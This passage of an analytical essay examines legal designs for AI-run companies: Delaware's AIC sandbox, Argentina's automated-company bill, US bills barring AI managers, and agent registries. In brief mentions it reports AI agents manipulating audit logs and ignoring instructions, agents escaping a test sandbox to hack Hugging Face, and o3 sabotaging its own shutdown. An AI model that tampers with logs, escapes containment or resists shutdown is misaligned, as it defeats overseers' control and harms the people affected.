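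On the top-up reading, the member pays the rest, because the draft requires it to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". To be adequately capitalized, an AIC needs assets greater than the minimum capital plus all its liabilities, including contingent ones, which it will owe only if some uncertain event happens, such as losing a lawsuit. After the accident, the AIC needs $3.25 million and has $250,000, so the member owes it another $3 million. Creditors can enforce this obligation on the AIC's behalf, and the victims recover everything.

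The capped reading fits the bill's purpose better. A liability shield that ended whenever harm exceeded the company's capital would protect the member only when it needed no protection. The draft also states that the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". If the member dissolves the AIC after the accident, the draft lets claimants collect from the member only what the AIC distributed to it. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who drafted most of the bill, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that the shield is like that of any limited liability company.

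The wording favours the top-up reading. The duty to contribute continues after the AIC is formed, and even after the member itself is dissolved. A victim's lawyer could argue that the "by way of contribution" clause does not apply because the member is paying its own debt to the AIC, not the AIC's debt to the victims. The unpaid contribution would be an asset that the AIC would have to collect if it were dissolved.

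Existing law offers a partial precedent. The LLC Act, as reproduced by LegalFix, sometimes lets a creditor who lent to a company enforce a contribution that a member had agreed to make. In one case published by the Delaware Courts, a man who had lent money to a company sued a co-founder for failing to put in the capital that the LLC agreement required. The AIC draft imposes the obligation by statute, with no ceiling, instead of relying on a member's advance agreement.

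Lawyers who have commented seem to lean towards the capped reading. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the owners' protection as the kind a traditional company gives. Fasken lists a failure to keep the AIC adequately capitalised among the exceptions to the shield, but asks what happens if the damage is more than the AIC can pay, and whether the law should require a parent-company guarantee. A guarantee would hardly be needed if the member already owed the difference. A court would probably lean the same way, but the legislature could settle the question in one sentence and should do so before passing the bill.

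Another clause makes this less clear. The AIC must reimburse the member for liabilities incurred as a member, except those arising from a breach of the member's duties of loyalty and care or from an improper distribution. The exceptions don't include failing to contribute capital, so on a literal reading the member could pay $3 million into the AIC and ask for it back, though it is hard to imagine a judge agreeing.

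Even the top-up reading helps victims only if the member has money. Suppose a large company sets up a new LLC with $500,000, and the LLC puts half into an AIC and becomes its member. The victims can reach $500,000 at most, or about 17% of their losses, because limited liability also protects the large company. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised too, but apparently against the same minimum. If the committee noticed the problem, it could reject the applicant or attach conditions.

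### The judgment-proof problem

A party that cannot pay for the harm it causes is judgment-proof, because winning a judgment against it is worth little. Its victims go uncompensated, and it has too little reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose an AIC has a 5% chance of causing the $3 million of harm, and a $20,000 safety check would remove the risk. The expected harm is $150,000, so the check is worth buying. But a member that can lose only the AIC's $250,000 has an expected loss of $12,500, so it saves money by skipping the check. In general, an owner who cares only about money will spend at most p × min(A, H) on prevention, where p is the chance of the accident, H is the harm and A is what the owner can lose. With $500,000 at stake, as with the LLC, the limit is $25,000, so the member would buy the check.

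Minimum capital is therefore a safety measure as well as a fund for victims. In this example, it would have to exceed $400,000 to change the member's decision. The right amount depends on the risk, and a minimum high enough for a chemical distributor would be far too high for an agent that designs logos. The draft separately requires capital that is "sufficient" for the AIC's business, which could adjust the amount to the risk if somebody enforced it.

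Compulsory insurance would probably work better. An insurer liable for the full $3 million would have good reason to insist on the safety check, or to charge the member for skipping it. The draft allows AICs to buy insurance but does not require it, which Fasken raises as an open question. Insurers would have very little data for pricing the risk, so cover might be expensive or hard to find at first.

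The calculation leaves out other incentives to be careful. A member with a profitable AIC could lose future earnings, its reputation and its place in the sandbox. Ordinary companies are often judgment-proof too, but their managers can lose their jobs or go to prison, and most have a conscience. The critics Fasken summarises stress that an AIC need not have any such people. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), who propose the A-corp, a registered entity that humans own and AIs run, expect such entities to respond rationally to liability. If an AIC's agent did so, it would still be responding to the loss of $250,000.

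### Activity logs as evidence

Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, the agent documents its own actions. An electronic mark is enough to sign each record, and the member must keep the records for at least two years after it leaves the sandbox. If the charger company had been an AIC, investigators could have looked up when the agent changed factories and what it paid. Those records might be better evidence than a human manager would have left after choosing the factory by phone.

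A business whose agents take 20,000 actions a day would produce 14.6 million log records in a two-year test. Krista Griffith, a state representative who helped to develop the proposal, said in Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* that an attorney would review the logs. The June text does not require this, and one attorney would have as many records to review as anyone else.

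A more basic concern is that the logs might be false. Fasken points to recent reports of AI agents ignoring instructions and manipulating audit logs, and asks how anyone can verify compliance if the agent may be able to influence the evidence. An agent could also sign a false record without meaning to deceive anyone, if it were as confused as Claudius was about its imaginary colleague.

The member could store the log where the agent can add entries but not change old ones. This would stop later tampering but not false entries. An auditor could catch some of those by comparing the log with records the agent does not control, such as bank statements and suppliers' emails. The draft requires neither precaution, although the committee could add them by rule.

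A member whose company kept bad records could lose its place in the sandbox but would probably keep its liability shield. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, interprets the shield as conditional on capital, logs and disclosure to counterparties. But only the capital condition is explicit in the June text, and failing to observe management formalities is not by itself a reason to hold the member liable. So if an agent's log were worthless, victims might lose their best evidence and still be unable to recover money from the member.

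The public would see little of this. Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the draft exempts from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act many of the records that firms submit to regulators, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise to test AI-run commerce "in daylight". The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, and it could also publish interim results.

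### The case for the AIC and the objections to it

The sponsors start from the claim that AI-run commerce is coming whether or not legislators like it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that prohibiting it would fail. Nay had earlier argued that a legal entity gives the law a definite target, and the two add that the entity makes an AI system legible, with an entry in a register and a record of what the agent did. If the United States offers no such entity, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, adds that agents are already making transactions with no clear party accountable when things go wrong.

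This case is most persuasive when the AIC is compared with what the law allows now. As an ordinary LLC, the charger company needs no minimum capital, keeps whatever logs it likes and tells its suppliers nothing about who is in charge. As an AIC, it would have money set aside, a member on the public register and an owner that had sworn it could switch the agent off. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* lists the preconditions for law to work when agents act, including identifying the responsible actors, tracing causation and, where the risks are significant, ensuring funds are available. An AIC would do better than an LLC on all of these.

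But the draft does not require anyone to use an AIC. A careless operator can stay with an LLC, and one who wants anonymity is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The sandbox would mostly attract firms willing to accept supervision, so its results might be poor evidence about other firms. The threat of moving offshore is a weak argument for a similar reason, since a firm that wants to escape the courts gains nothing from a legal form designed to make it easier to sue.

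David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worries about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Patibanda-Sanchez had suggested one problem it might solve when she told the state's AI Commission that an agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules, Government Technology reports. But the founder who formed a Delaware LLC through Claude needed only an identity check to satisfy them. So Hoffman seems right that businesses do not need a new legal form to let an agent run a company.

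Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state is not trying to shield anyone from liability and only wants to define who is liable. The draft does define this, but it also contains a liability shield. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that companies' incentive to take part is the chance to test an autonomous entity with such a shield.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thinks the most likely outcome is "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy rationale, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. Zeberkiewicz's comparison with any other LLC partly answers this objection, since the law already protects a sole owner who runs a business personally. However, the usual argument for limited liability is that it lets people invest in businesses they cannot supervise. The member of an AIC chooses the agent,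 can retrain it and can read everything it records, so the member needs that protection less than a small shareholder does.

Christopher Bruner, who teaches business law at the University of Georgia, objects that there is no overall plan for handling the fallout from AI-run companies. He hopes officials would keep hazardous businesses out but sees nothing in the proposal that guarantees it. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" and added that he did not think a company would do that. Griffith responds to such criticism by citing the ban on dealing with the public and the duty to disclose, and says her subcommittee spent a lot of time on protecting Delawareans. Those safeguards would help the AIC's trading partners most. A bystander, or a customer of the shop that bought the chargers, would have to rely on the committee's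 judgment and the AIC's capital.

In July 2026, soon after the draft appeared, a swarm of AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Callahan told WHYY that this involved a technical sandbox, a sealed computing environment, while Delaware is proposing a legal one, and that the difference is "like a firewall and a fire code". He is right that a technical failure is no reason to abandon legal rules, but Delaware's legal sandbox also relies on technical controls. It depends on the agent's logs being accurate and on the member being able to switch the agent off. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, is sceptical of the proposal's protections because much of the drafting came before the breaches were public. He also thinks the shield will encourage people to use riskier models.

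### State revenue and rival jurisdictions

Delaware earns more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its state revenue, from companies that have their legal home there. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of entity would be "a really huge benefit" to that revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, so Delaware would need 20,000 of them to increase that revenue by about 1%. A sandbox will not produce nearly that many. The money would come later if the state made AICs permanent, which Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to do if the tests go well.

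Delaware also faces competition from other jurisdictions. Fasken describes how Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away from Delaware with laws friendlier to management, and Argentina has a bill for non-human corporations. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban called for a governor to let anyone incorporate using an AI agent, saying the first to market "makes a killing". Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" The state had already advertised the sandbox to AI developers in 2025, when Delaware News quoted Patibanda-Sanchez as telling them that "Delaware is where you want to be".

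Delaware's courts and company law are good partly because the state earns so much from them, so wanting the revenue does not make the proposal a bad one. But because companies choose where to incorporate and the people an AIC might harm have no say, a state competing for AICs has an incentive to set the minimum capital low and interpret the shield broadly. If it doesn't, a rival can offer better terms. The offshore argument therefore gives Delaware a reason to act early, but also a reason to require little of AICs.

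### Where the bill stands

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He was concerned that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he also warned of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use the rules to lock out competitors, and complained that a project advertised as transparent was being developed in secret. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November.

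Comer's worry about capture has some basis. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the official who would run the scheme wrote the plan with the founder of the firm building it. Nay does not sit on the subcommittee, and the only payment to Norm Ai that Delaware Public Media reports is $10,000 for consulting in September. But Patibanda-Sanchez's department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai or what agreements the state had with it. Zeberkiewicz's law firm defends its role by saying that practising lawyers have always helped write Delaware's company statutes.

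Meyer replied publicly that a Kentucky congressman had written to him five days before an election, and that he would wait for the politics to calm down. His reply did not address the shield, and Delaware does not appear to have published a fuller answer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of the House in November, so Comer should lose his chairmanship in January. The concern may outlast his chairmanship, since Burns shares much of it and told Delaware Public Media that worries about AI are not partisan.

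In late October, Griffith said Delaware's AI Commission had questions about the draft and had not yet sent it to the governor or the legislature. The General Assembly could take up the bill when it returns in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

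## Argentina's non-human corporation and American bills against AI managers

Argentina's government has gone further than Delaware. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill that would make AI-run companies a permanent part of ordinary company law, with no test period and no committee to admit them. President Javier Milei has promoted the bill abroad as the birth of the "non-human corporation", but most of it has nothing to do with AI. It would replace a companies law in force since 1972 and, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, give owners much more freedom to write their own rules.

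A non-human corporation would be a large change from current Argentine law. El Cronista reports that the law has no concept of a company without people, since a company's partners must be humans or entities that humans represent.

### Two kinds of company

The bill would recognise two forms of AI-run business. Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an "automated company" as a company of any type that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must include "Automated" in its name and is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause. The charger company would probably qualify.

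The other form is the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO runs on rules written into software, called its protocol, and records its transactions on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. Its members hold digital tokens and may be able to vote on some decisions. A company that uses a blockchain only for record-keeping does not count as a DAO.

Neither form would make an AI system a legal person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company would hold the rights, debts and property. But it also cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who read the original text as allowing AI agents to sit on a company's board in place of people. The provisions on DAOs are stricter and require human administrators.

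### The people the bill still requires

The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) identifies four people on whom the bill still relies: the DAO's legal representative, promoter and compliance officer, and any director who configures or supervises an AI system.

A DAO's legal representative is one of its human administrators and signs whatever needs a person's signature. The public register must show when administrators take office and when they leave, so outsiders can tell who held the post at any time. An administrator is liable for harm caused by deliberate wrongdoing, by abuse of the post's powers, or by breaking the law, the company's constitution or the instructions of its competent body. Inattention is not listed as a ground for liability, though a court might treat it as a breach of a general legal duty.

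Making representatives liable for disobeying instructions could even work against human direction. If a DAO's constitution leaves a decision to the protocol, a representative who refuses to sign the result may be breaking the rules, so signing everything would be safer for the representative. Whether the representative can also stop a payment that needs no signature depends on the code.

A DAO needs a compliance officer only where money-laundering rules apply. One that has to register with Argentina's financial intelligence unit, as a DAO trading in crypto-assets might, must give this job to one of its representatives. The duty presumably lasts as long as the registration does. Unlike the other three, a compliance officer has a legal reason to look at transactions as they happen, but the purpose is to find suspicious money. An officer at the charger company would have seen nothing suspicious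 about its payment to the factory.

The director who configures or supervises an AI system matters most for human direction. According to legal commentary cited by The Next Web, this director remains answerable for what the system does, so the duty falls on somebody who can change how it behaves. The duty starts when the director takes on that work, but when it ends is less clear. If a director sets a payment limit in 2027 and resigns, and a successor removes the limit in 2029, the first director should not be liable for a payment made in 2030, but a victim might struggle to prove which settings caused the loss.

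This duty also gives directors a reason to avoid involvement with the system, since a director who neither configures nor supervises it may escape liability. If the Buenos Aires researchers are right, an automated company could have a board of only AI agents, with no human director to hold accountable.

### How long the promoter stays liable

The promoter signs the founding document and sets up the DAO. The promoter has unlimited liability, but only for obligations from the formation period. Liability to outsiders ends once the DAO is properly registered, because the DAO then takes over those obligations.

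Suppose a promoter signs a $60,000 contract for computing power in March and registers the DAO in May. If the bill falls due in April, the supplier can pursue the promoter for the whole amount, but from May it must pursue the DAO. If the DAO's agent buys defective chargers three years later and they cause $300,000 of damage, the promoter is not liable to the victims merely for having been the promoter.

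Liability fixed at formation therefore cannot cover decisions made years later. The promoter might still be liable on other grounds, such as for staying on as an administrator or for carelessly writing the part of the protocol that caused the harm. Critics cited by The Next Web think the promoter's liability may prove weak once the entity makes decisions that no person fully understands, but
in most cases it would have ended well before then.

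Argentina could keep promoters liable for longer, say ten years. This would give a wealthy promoter a strong reason to build in safeguards, but it would also affect who volunteers. Suppose a DAO has a 1% chance each year of causing $3 million of harm that it cannot pay for. The chance over ten years is about 10%, so a promoter who could pay in full would expect to lose about $300,000. A promoter with only $5,000 would expect to lose about $500 and might sign for a modest fee. A longer period would therefore do little good without compulsory insurance, because the promoters who volunteered would tend to be judgment-proof.

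The rules on DAO members last longer. The protocol must admit only members who have passed an identity check, and the DAO can be dissolved if the protocol is changed to remove that check. The DAO must also keep digital records that let outsiders reconstruct its finances at any past date. Officials can demand information about how its technology works, but they need a court order for anything protected as intellectual property or a trade secret, which could easily include the software that chose the factory.

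### The government's retreat

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill in a Senate committee in June. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that it drew objections over liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. At a second meeting in August, Ricardo Nissen, who had twice run the companies regulator in Buenos Aires, told senators that the bill's main purpose was to free business owners from any responsibility. La Nación's *Senado* reports that the head of the financial intelligence unit supported the bill because it would give the authorities direct access to monitor and trace companies.

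On 19 August the government changed course. Patricia Bullrich, the leader of its Senate bloc, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). She spoke of "physical" responsible people and human control, but also said that the administrative body should include at least one *persona jurídica*, a legal entity, competent to control automated systems. She may have misspoken, but iProfesional also understands the plan as accepting either a human being or a legal entity. If that wording became law, the party accountable to a victim might be another company rather than a human.

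Even a human administrator might not have enough power. On a board with three AI agents and one human, the human would lose every disputed vote three to one. Requiring administrators to be competent is sensible, and Delaware's draft has no such requirement for its member representatives. But a competent administrator who saw that the agent had changed factories would also need the power to stop the payment without anyone else's agreement.

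The government does not appear to have published the bill's final wording, and there is no sign that the Senate voted on it before ordinary sessions closed on 30 November (Perfil, *Vandalismo rural y bullying*). Milei then called Congress back for December to consider only eleven listed topics. The list in Ámbito's *El Gobierno confirmó el llamado a sesiones extraordinarias* (2026) does not include the companies bill. Unless he adds it or calls another special session, the bill will have to wait until ordinary sessions begin in March 2027. A separate proposal in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, covers automated companies and DAOs and includes "human responsibility" in its title.

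### Milei and his critics

Milei made his case in the *Financial Times*, and Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, recounts the resulting exchange in Mint, an Indian business newspaper. Milei traced limited liability to the Dutch East India Company, founded in the early 1600s. He argued that limited liability encouraged investors to back uncertain ventures by capping their losses, and that AI now needs the same protection.

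The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that people must run companies so that someone can be jailed for a company's crimes. He argued that the lack of a clearly accountable human would create the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. He also used Milei's own example, the Dutch East India Company, to argue against him. The company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built the city of Batavia in its place, and ruled the region from there as a private empire. Harari warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia".

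Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop does, and that developers should resist any illusion that their systems are like persons.

Milei answered that a legal category would make AI-run entities easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named entity to hold accountable instead of software operating out of sight. He pointed out to Harari that nobody jails a corporation today. The state punishes it with fines, asset seizure and dissolution, and an AI-run company would face all three.

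Suleyman's objection mostly does not apply to the bill, which gives legal standing to the company but not to its AI agent. It applies better to appointing AI agents to boards, since companies do not appoint other machines as directors.

Milei's point about regulation is partly right. The word "Automated" in a company's name would warn suppliers and customers, and a victim would know which company to sue. But an AI-run business that forms an ordinary company already has a name and an entry in a register. According to Marval, the bill would also stop the officials who keep those registers from issuing rules that restrict or add conditions to what it allows. El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reports that officials from two provinces called the bill an intrusion on provincial powers. Milei's government has also promised to keep AI free of regulation,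 which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the new category would make regulating it easier.

### Whether penalties deter a company with nobody in it

Two of Milei's three penalties can work even if a company has no people in it. Seizing its assets can compensate victims, and dissolving it can stop it from trading. The third, a fine, is mainly a deterrent, so it works only if whoever makes the company's decisions considers it beforehand.

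Matthan argues that nobody in a company run by AI would feel the effect of a fine or dissolution. A fine deters an ordinary company because its workers and owners feel the loss, and workers fear dissolution because they would lose their jobs. He writes that an AI system with no sense of ownership feels nothing when the state takes its assets.

A fine can affect an agent's choices even though the agent feels no fear. Suppose a safety test for the chargers costs $15,000, and skipping it brings a 10% chance of a $200,000 fine. The expected fine is $20,000, so an agent told to maximise the company's long-term assets would buy the test. If it were told to maximise this quarter's sales, and the fine would arrive two years later, it would skip the test. The deterrent effect therefore depends on the agent's instructions, which a regulator may not know.

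Human owners therefore matter even if they take no part in daily decisions. An owner who has paid a $200,000 fine has good reason to rewrite the agent's instructions. If no human owns the company, as Milei's plan would allow, nobody may have both the reason and the power to do so. The agent might be able to rewrite its own instructions, but the state would then be relying on it to choose better ones. Lenders and insurers might insist on changes, but only if the company needed their money.

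The threat of prison can deter a manager even when the company has too little money to pay a fine. This seems to be the best argument for Harari's position. But the manager must have committed a crime, and someone who merely failed to notice what an AI agent was doing often will not have.

Matthan also asks whether an AI system might fear dissolution. He cites a 2025 study in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. He thinks such behaviour comes from the incentives that developers create, not from an innate trait that the law could use. But a deterrent can influence behaviour whatever its origin. More importantly, dissolving a company does not shut down its software. The same agent could be running a new company within days, and unless officials could recognise it, the penalty would have removed only the old company's name and bank balance. Human managers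 can also start again, but courts can ban them from running companies.

The history supports Harari and Matthan less than they suggest. The men who burned Jayakarta were accountable too, at least on paper. Matthan's example is the British East India Company, which raised the land tax in Bengal from about a tenth of a farmer's earnings to nearly half, and kept collecting it through a famine that killed an estimated 10 million people. He argues that Britain controlled the company by pursuing the men who ran it, Robert Clive and Warren Hastings. But Parliament ended its inquiry into Clive by praising his services, and the House of Lords acquitted Hastings after a seven-year trial. The company's rule in India ended when the Crown took over in 1858, which looks more like one of Milei's penalties.

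Milei's reply works reasonably well for a company whose human owners have a lot to lose and can change what its agent does. If no human owns the company, seizure and dissolution can limit the damage, but a fine probably would not reliably prevent it.

### American laws against AI personhood and AI managers

Some American states have taken the opposite approach and tried to keep AI out of legal roles. Idaho and Utah already have short statutes that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. These statutes would barely affect the charger company, because the company is the legal person and its agent does not need to be one. They may stop an AI system from formally managing an LLC, since the uniform act defines a manager as a "person", but the agent could do the same work without the title.

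Ohio's House Bill 469 is more direct. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities", deny them legal personhood and forbid anyone to marry one. It would also bar them from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity. An appointment that broke this rule would be "void" and have "no legal effect".

Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican who introduced the bill, wants to keep humans firmly in control of machines, Fox News reports. But the clause on company roles bars AI from holding them without requiring that a human hold them instead. An LLC could comply even if its manager were another company and an AI agent made every decision. The clause requires less than Delaware's existing rule that corporate directors be natural persons, which at least gives a corporation a named human director.

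Voiding an appointment would also change little in practice. If the charger company had named its agent as manager, the agent would lose the title, but the purchase order would probably still bind the company under existing rules on electronic contracts. The company could remove the title from its documents and let the agent continue as before.

A court could decide that an operating agreement like Bayern's, under which a company does whatever its software determines, gives the software a "similar role" to a manager's. The clause would then void the arrangement itself. But the court would have to decide where such a role begins, since many ordinary businesses let software set their prices or approve their refunds. A company that kept one person to sign whatever the agent proposed would probably fall outside the clause, which would encourage the accountability in name only that requiring a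 human is supposed to prevent.

The bill also places duties on the developers, manufacturers and owners of AI systems (Meeker, 2025, *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*). These duties are more relevant to how a system behaves than a ban on job titles is, but the owner of an AI system can be a company rather than a person.

Missouri's proposed "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" has the same weakness. It would also ban AI officers, directors and managers, but the Missouri House of Representatives' summary defines a "person" as a human being or any entity with legal personhood, excluding AI, so a company counts as a person. Legislators introduced a version in 2025 and brought it back for the 2026 session.

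Ohio's bill has moved slowly, although Claggett chairs the committee that is considering it. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists hearings on 21 October and 4 November 2025, at which Claggett and two outside witnesses spoke in favour. The committee had not sent the bill to the full House by April 2026, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before the two-year session ends in December.

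If Ohio passed the bill, a business there that wanted an AI manager might form its company in another state, whose law would then generally govern who runs it. If Delaware ever allowed AICs, one formed there would have a strong argument that Ohio could not void its manager's appointment.

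## Registered identities that trace an AI agent to a responsible person

The proposals in Delaware, Argentina and Ohio all regulate companies, so they do little to help someone who has dealt with an AI agent and cannot tell which company it works for. Agent identifiers address this by linking each agent to the person or company it acts for.

*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and co-authors, was an early proposal. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 added a reason to register agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) note that the attacking agents were eventually traced to OpenAI, but fear that a future attacker could avoid being traced. AI systems that act on no person's behalf might also try to run themselves on poorly monitored computers. In either case, the victims would have nobody to sue.

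Identifiers would probably not have stopped the attack, because software can break into a server without identifying itself. They work where somebody can refuse service to an agent that lacks one. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter checks before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological materials. An attacker that had to rent chips would leave at least one record, but a company testing agents on its own machines would not face any of these checks.

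### How the August 2026 proposal works

Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University, and Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Their proposal came out of a workshop that month with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators, standards bodies and industry.

An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would link it to a principal and issue it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. "Pseudonymous" means that the identifier does not reveal who the principal is. "Pairwise" means that the agent shows a different identifier to each party it deals with, so two suppliers cannot compare identifiers and discover that they share a customer. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a license plate, which reveals little by itself but can be traced to the owner through a register.

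The registry would also hold an agent profile that names the principal and states what the agent may do and who authorised it. The profile would include an "agent bill of materials" listing the AI models the agent uses, the tests they have undergone and the company that provides the agent. Other entries, such as a short description of the agent's goal, could depend on the industry.

A counterparty can choose to ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular entries in the profile. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data, including the link between the code and the principal, in escrow and release it only through due process of law after the agent has caused harm.

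Hadfield and colleagues say none of this needs new legislation or a new government body, because existing and proposed technical standards already support verifiable claims about an agent and its principal. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current standards can prove that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. Both could be right, because a standard can carry the claim that an agent works for a particular company, but someone has to check whether the claim is true. In the August design the registry would do this, though Hadfield and colleagues leave open how thoroughly it must check.

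### Tracing an unpaid order

Suppose the charger company registers its agent, and the agent orders 10,000 chargers from a new factory for $40,000, payable 60 days after delivery. The factory confirms that the agent's identifier exists and ships the goods. Sixty-one days after delivery, the factory has not been paid and the agent has stopped responding. The factory obtains a court order, the escrow holder releases the principal's name, and the factory sues the charger company. Without the identifier, the factory might have had only an email address to help it find the company.

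The trace can fail at registration because Hadfield and colleagues want a link to a responsible "legal person", which can be a company. If the principal is an LLC formed for this one order, with $500 in the bank, the factory gets almost nothing even if the registry works perfectly. The registry could also require the name of a living person, but the August design does not.

Copying or merging agents after they are registered causes problems. The company might send 50 copies of its agent to 50 factories, or merge the agent with one belonging to a marketing firm. The merged agent has two principals, and each can blame the part that came from the other. Hadfield and colleagues recognize this difficulty and say an identification system must track an agent's ancestry and permissions, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they do not explain how.

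A stolen credential is arguably worse than a missing one. If a thief uses the charger company's credential to place the order, the trace leads quickly and convincingly to the wrong principal, who then has to prove that the credential was stolen.

The factory may also never check, because it could lose the sale to a competitor that asks fewer questions. An agent with no identifier can keep looking until it finds a supplier that does not ask for one.

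If the agent had paid a deposit by bank transfer, the bank's records would give investigators a second way to identify the principal. Cryptocurrency can prevent this because it lacks an identity layer, as Hadfield and colleagues point out. They also note that nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. They suggest that AI developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. That would restrain most agents, but a person planning a fraud could give the instruction.

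If each of these five links held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the factory would have about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of reaching a principal who could pay. But the links are unlikely to be independent, because a fraudster would choose a shell company, a careless supplier and cryptocurrency all at once, while an honest business would probably use none of these. Tracing would therefore be most reliable for the people who are least likely to hide. It would still be useful, because careless businesses also cause harm and many of them would register correctly.

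The design's privacy also hides defaults from other suppliers. Each supplier sees a different code, so a second factory cannot tell that the agent failed to pay the first. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that records of past behaviour help sustain cooperation because future trading partners can punish an agent that cheated. They add that long records might lead everyone to crowd around the few agents with good histories, and that agents might falsify or erase their records. A registry could recover some of the benefit of such records by publishing an agent's defaults without naming its principal.

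### Who would have to register and who would have to check

The August design and Werbach's proposal both rely on voluntary registration, but Werbach's adds a legal reward. Basic registration, the lowest of three tiers, gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes the agent a defined object of legal governance and brings legal protections, with limited liability as the incentive. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available for claims, and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. Courts could set limited liability aside in cases of abuse. Werbach expects the registry's information to make an insurance market possible, after which the system would sustain itself without government mandates.

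The bond is the most useful part for the factory, which could collect its $40,000 from a $50,000 bond without tracing anyone. Rewarding registration with limited liability is more problematic, because it reduces what the principal stands to lose, and that potential loss was supposed to make the principal careful. A principal who already has limited liability through an LLC may also see little reason to register.

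Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the law should require AI agents to be registered. Her model is corporate registration. A company that does business in an American state must register an address where it can receive legal papers, so a claimant can sue it without first finding the shareholders. She thinks agents that act with high autonomy will also need public, durable and traceable identification, much as some securities markets already require codes for trading algorithms.

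Hadfield argues that if the law also required counterparties to verify an agent's registration, the state could use registration as an off-switch. An official who learned that the charger company's agent was buying dangerous goods could revoke its registration, and law-abiding suppliers would then stop dealing with it. Unlike tracing after a default, this gives someone power over the agent while it is still operating. But the official could only stop the agent from trading, and could not tell it to buy from a different factory, as a manager could.

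Hadfield also explains that a private registry can manage relations between the parties to a transaction and among its own members, but that covering third parties requires public registration. A customer whose kitchen burned down, for example, never agreed to any registry's rules. Because Hadfield also helped write the August proposal, the voluntary scheme looks more like a first step than an alternative to legislation.

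Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would compel both sides. Agents that take economically significant actions would have to present credentials, and businesses and platforms would have to verify them. They give four reasons why voluntary checking will not be enough:

1. Accidents often involve strangers. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle had no chance to check anything beforehand.
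2. A deceptive agent can present false credentials.
3. Some counterparties want anonymity as much as the agent does, such as a buyer of illegal goods.
4. Others would rather not know, since checking costs money and might lose them a sale.

Their suggested penalties include excluding unregistered agents from the legitimate financial system and holding counterparties jointly liable if they fail to verify an agent's registration. Joint liability could help people who never dealt with the agent. If a shop bought chargers from an unregistered agent without checking, and the chargers caused fires, customers might be able to sue the shop, which probably has more money than the agent's principal. That risk would give the shop a strong reason to insist on a valid credential.

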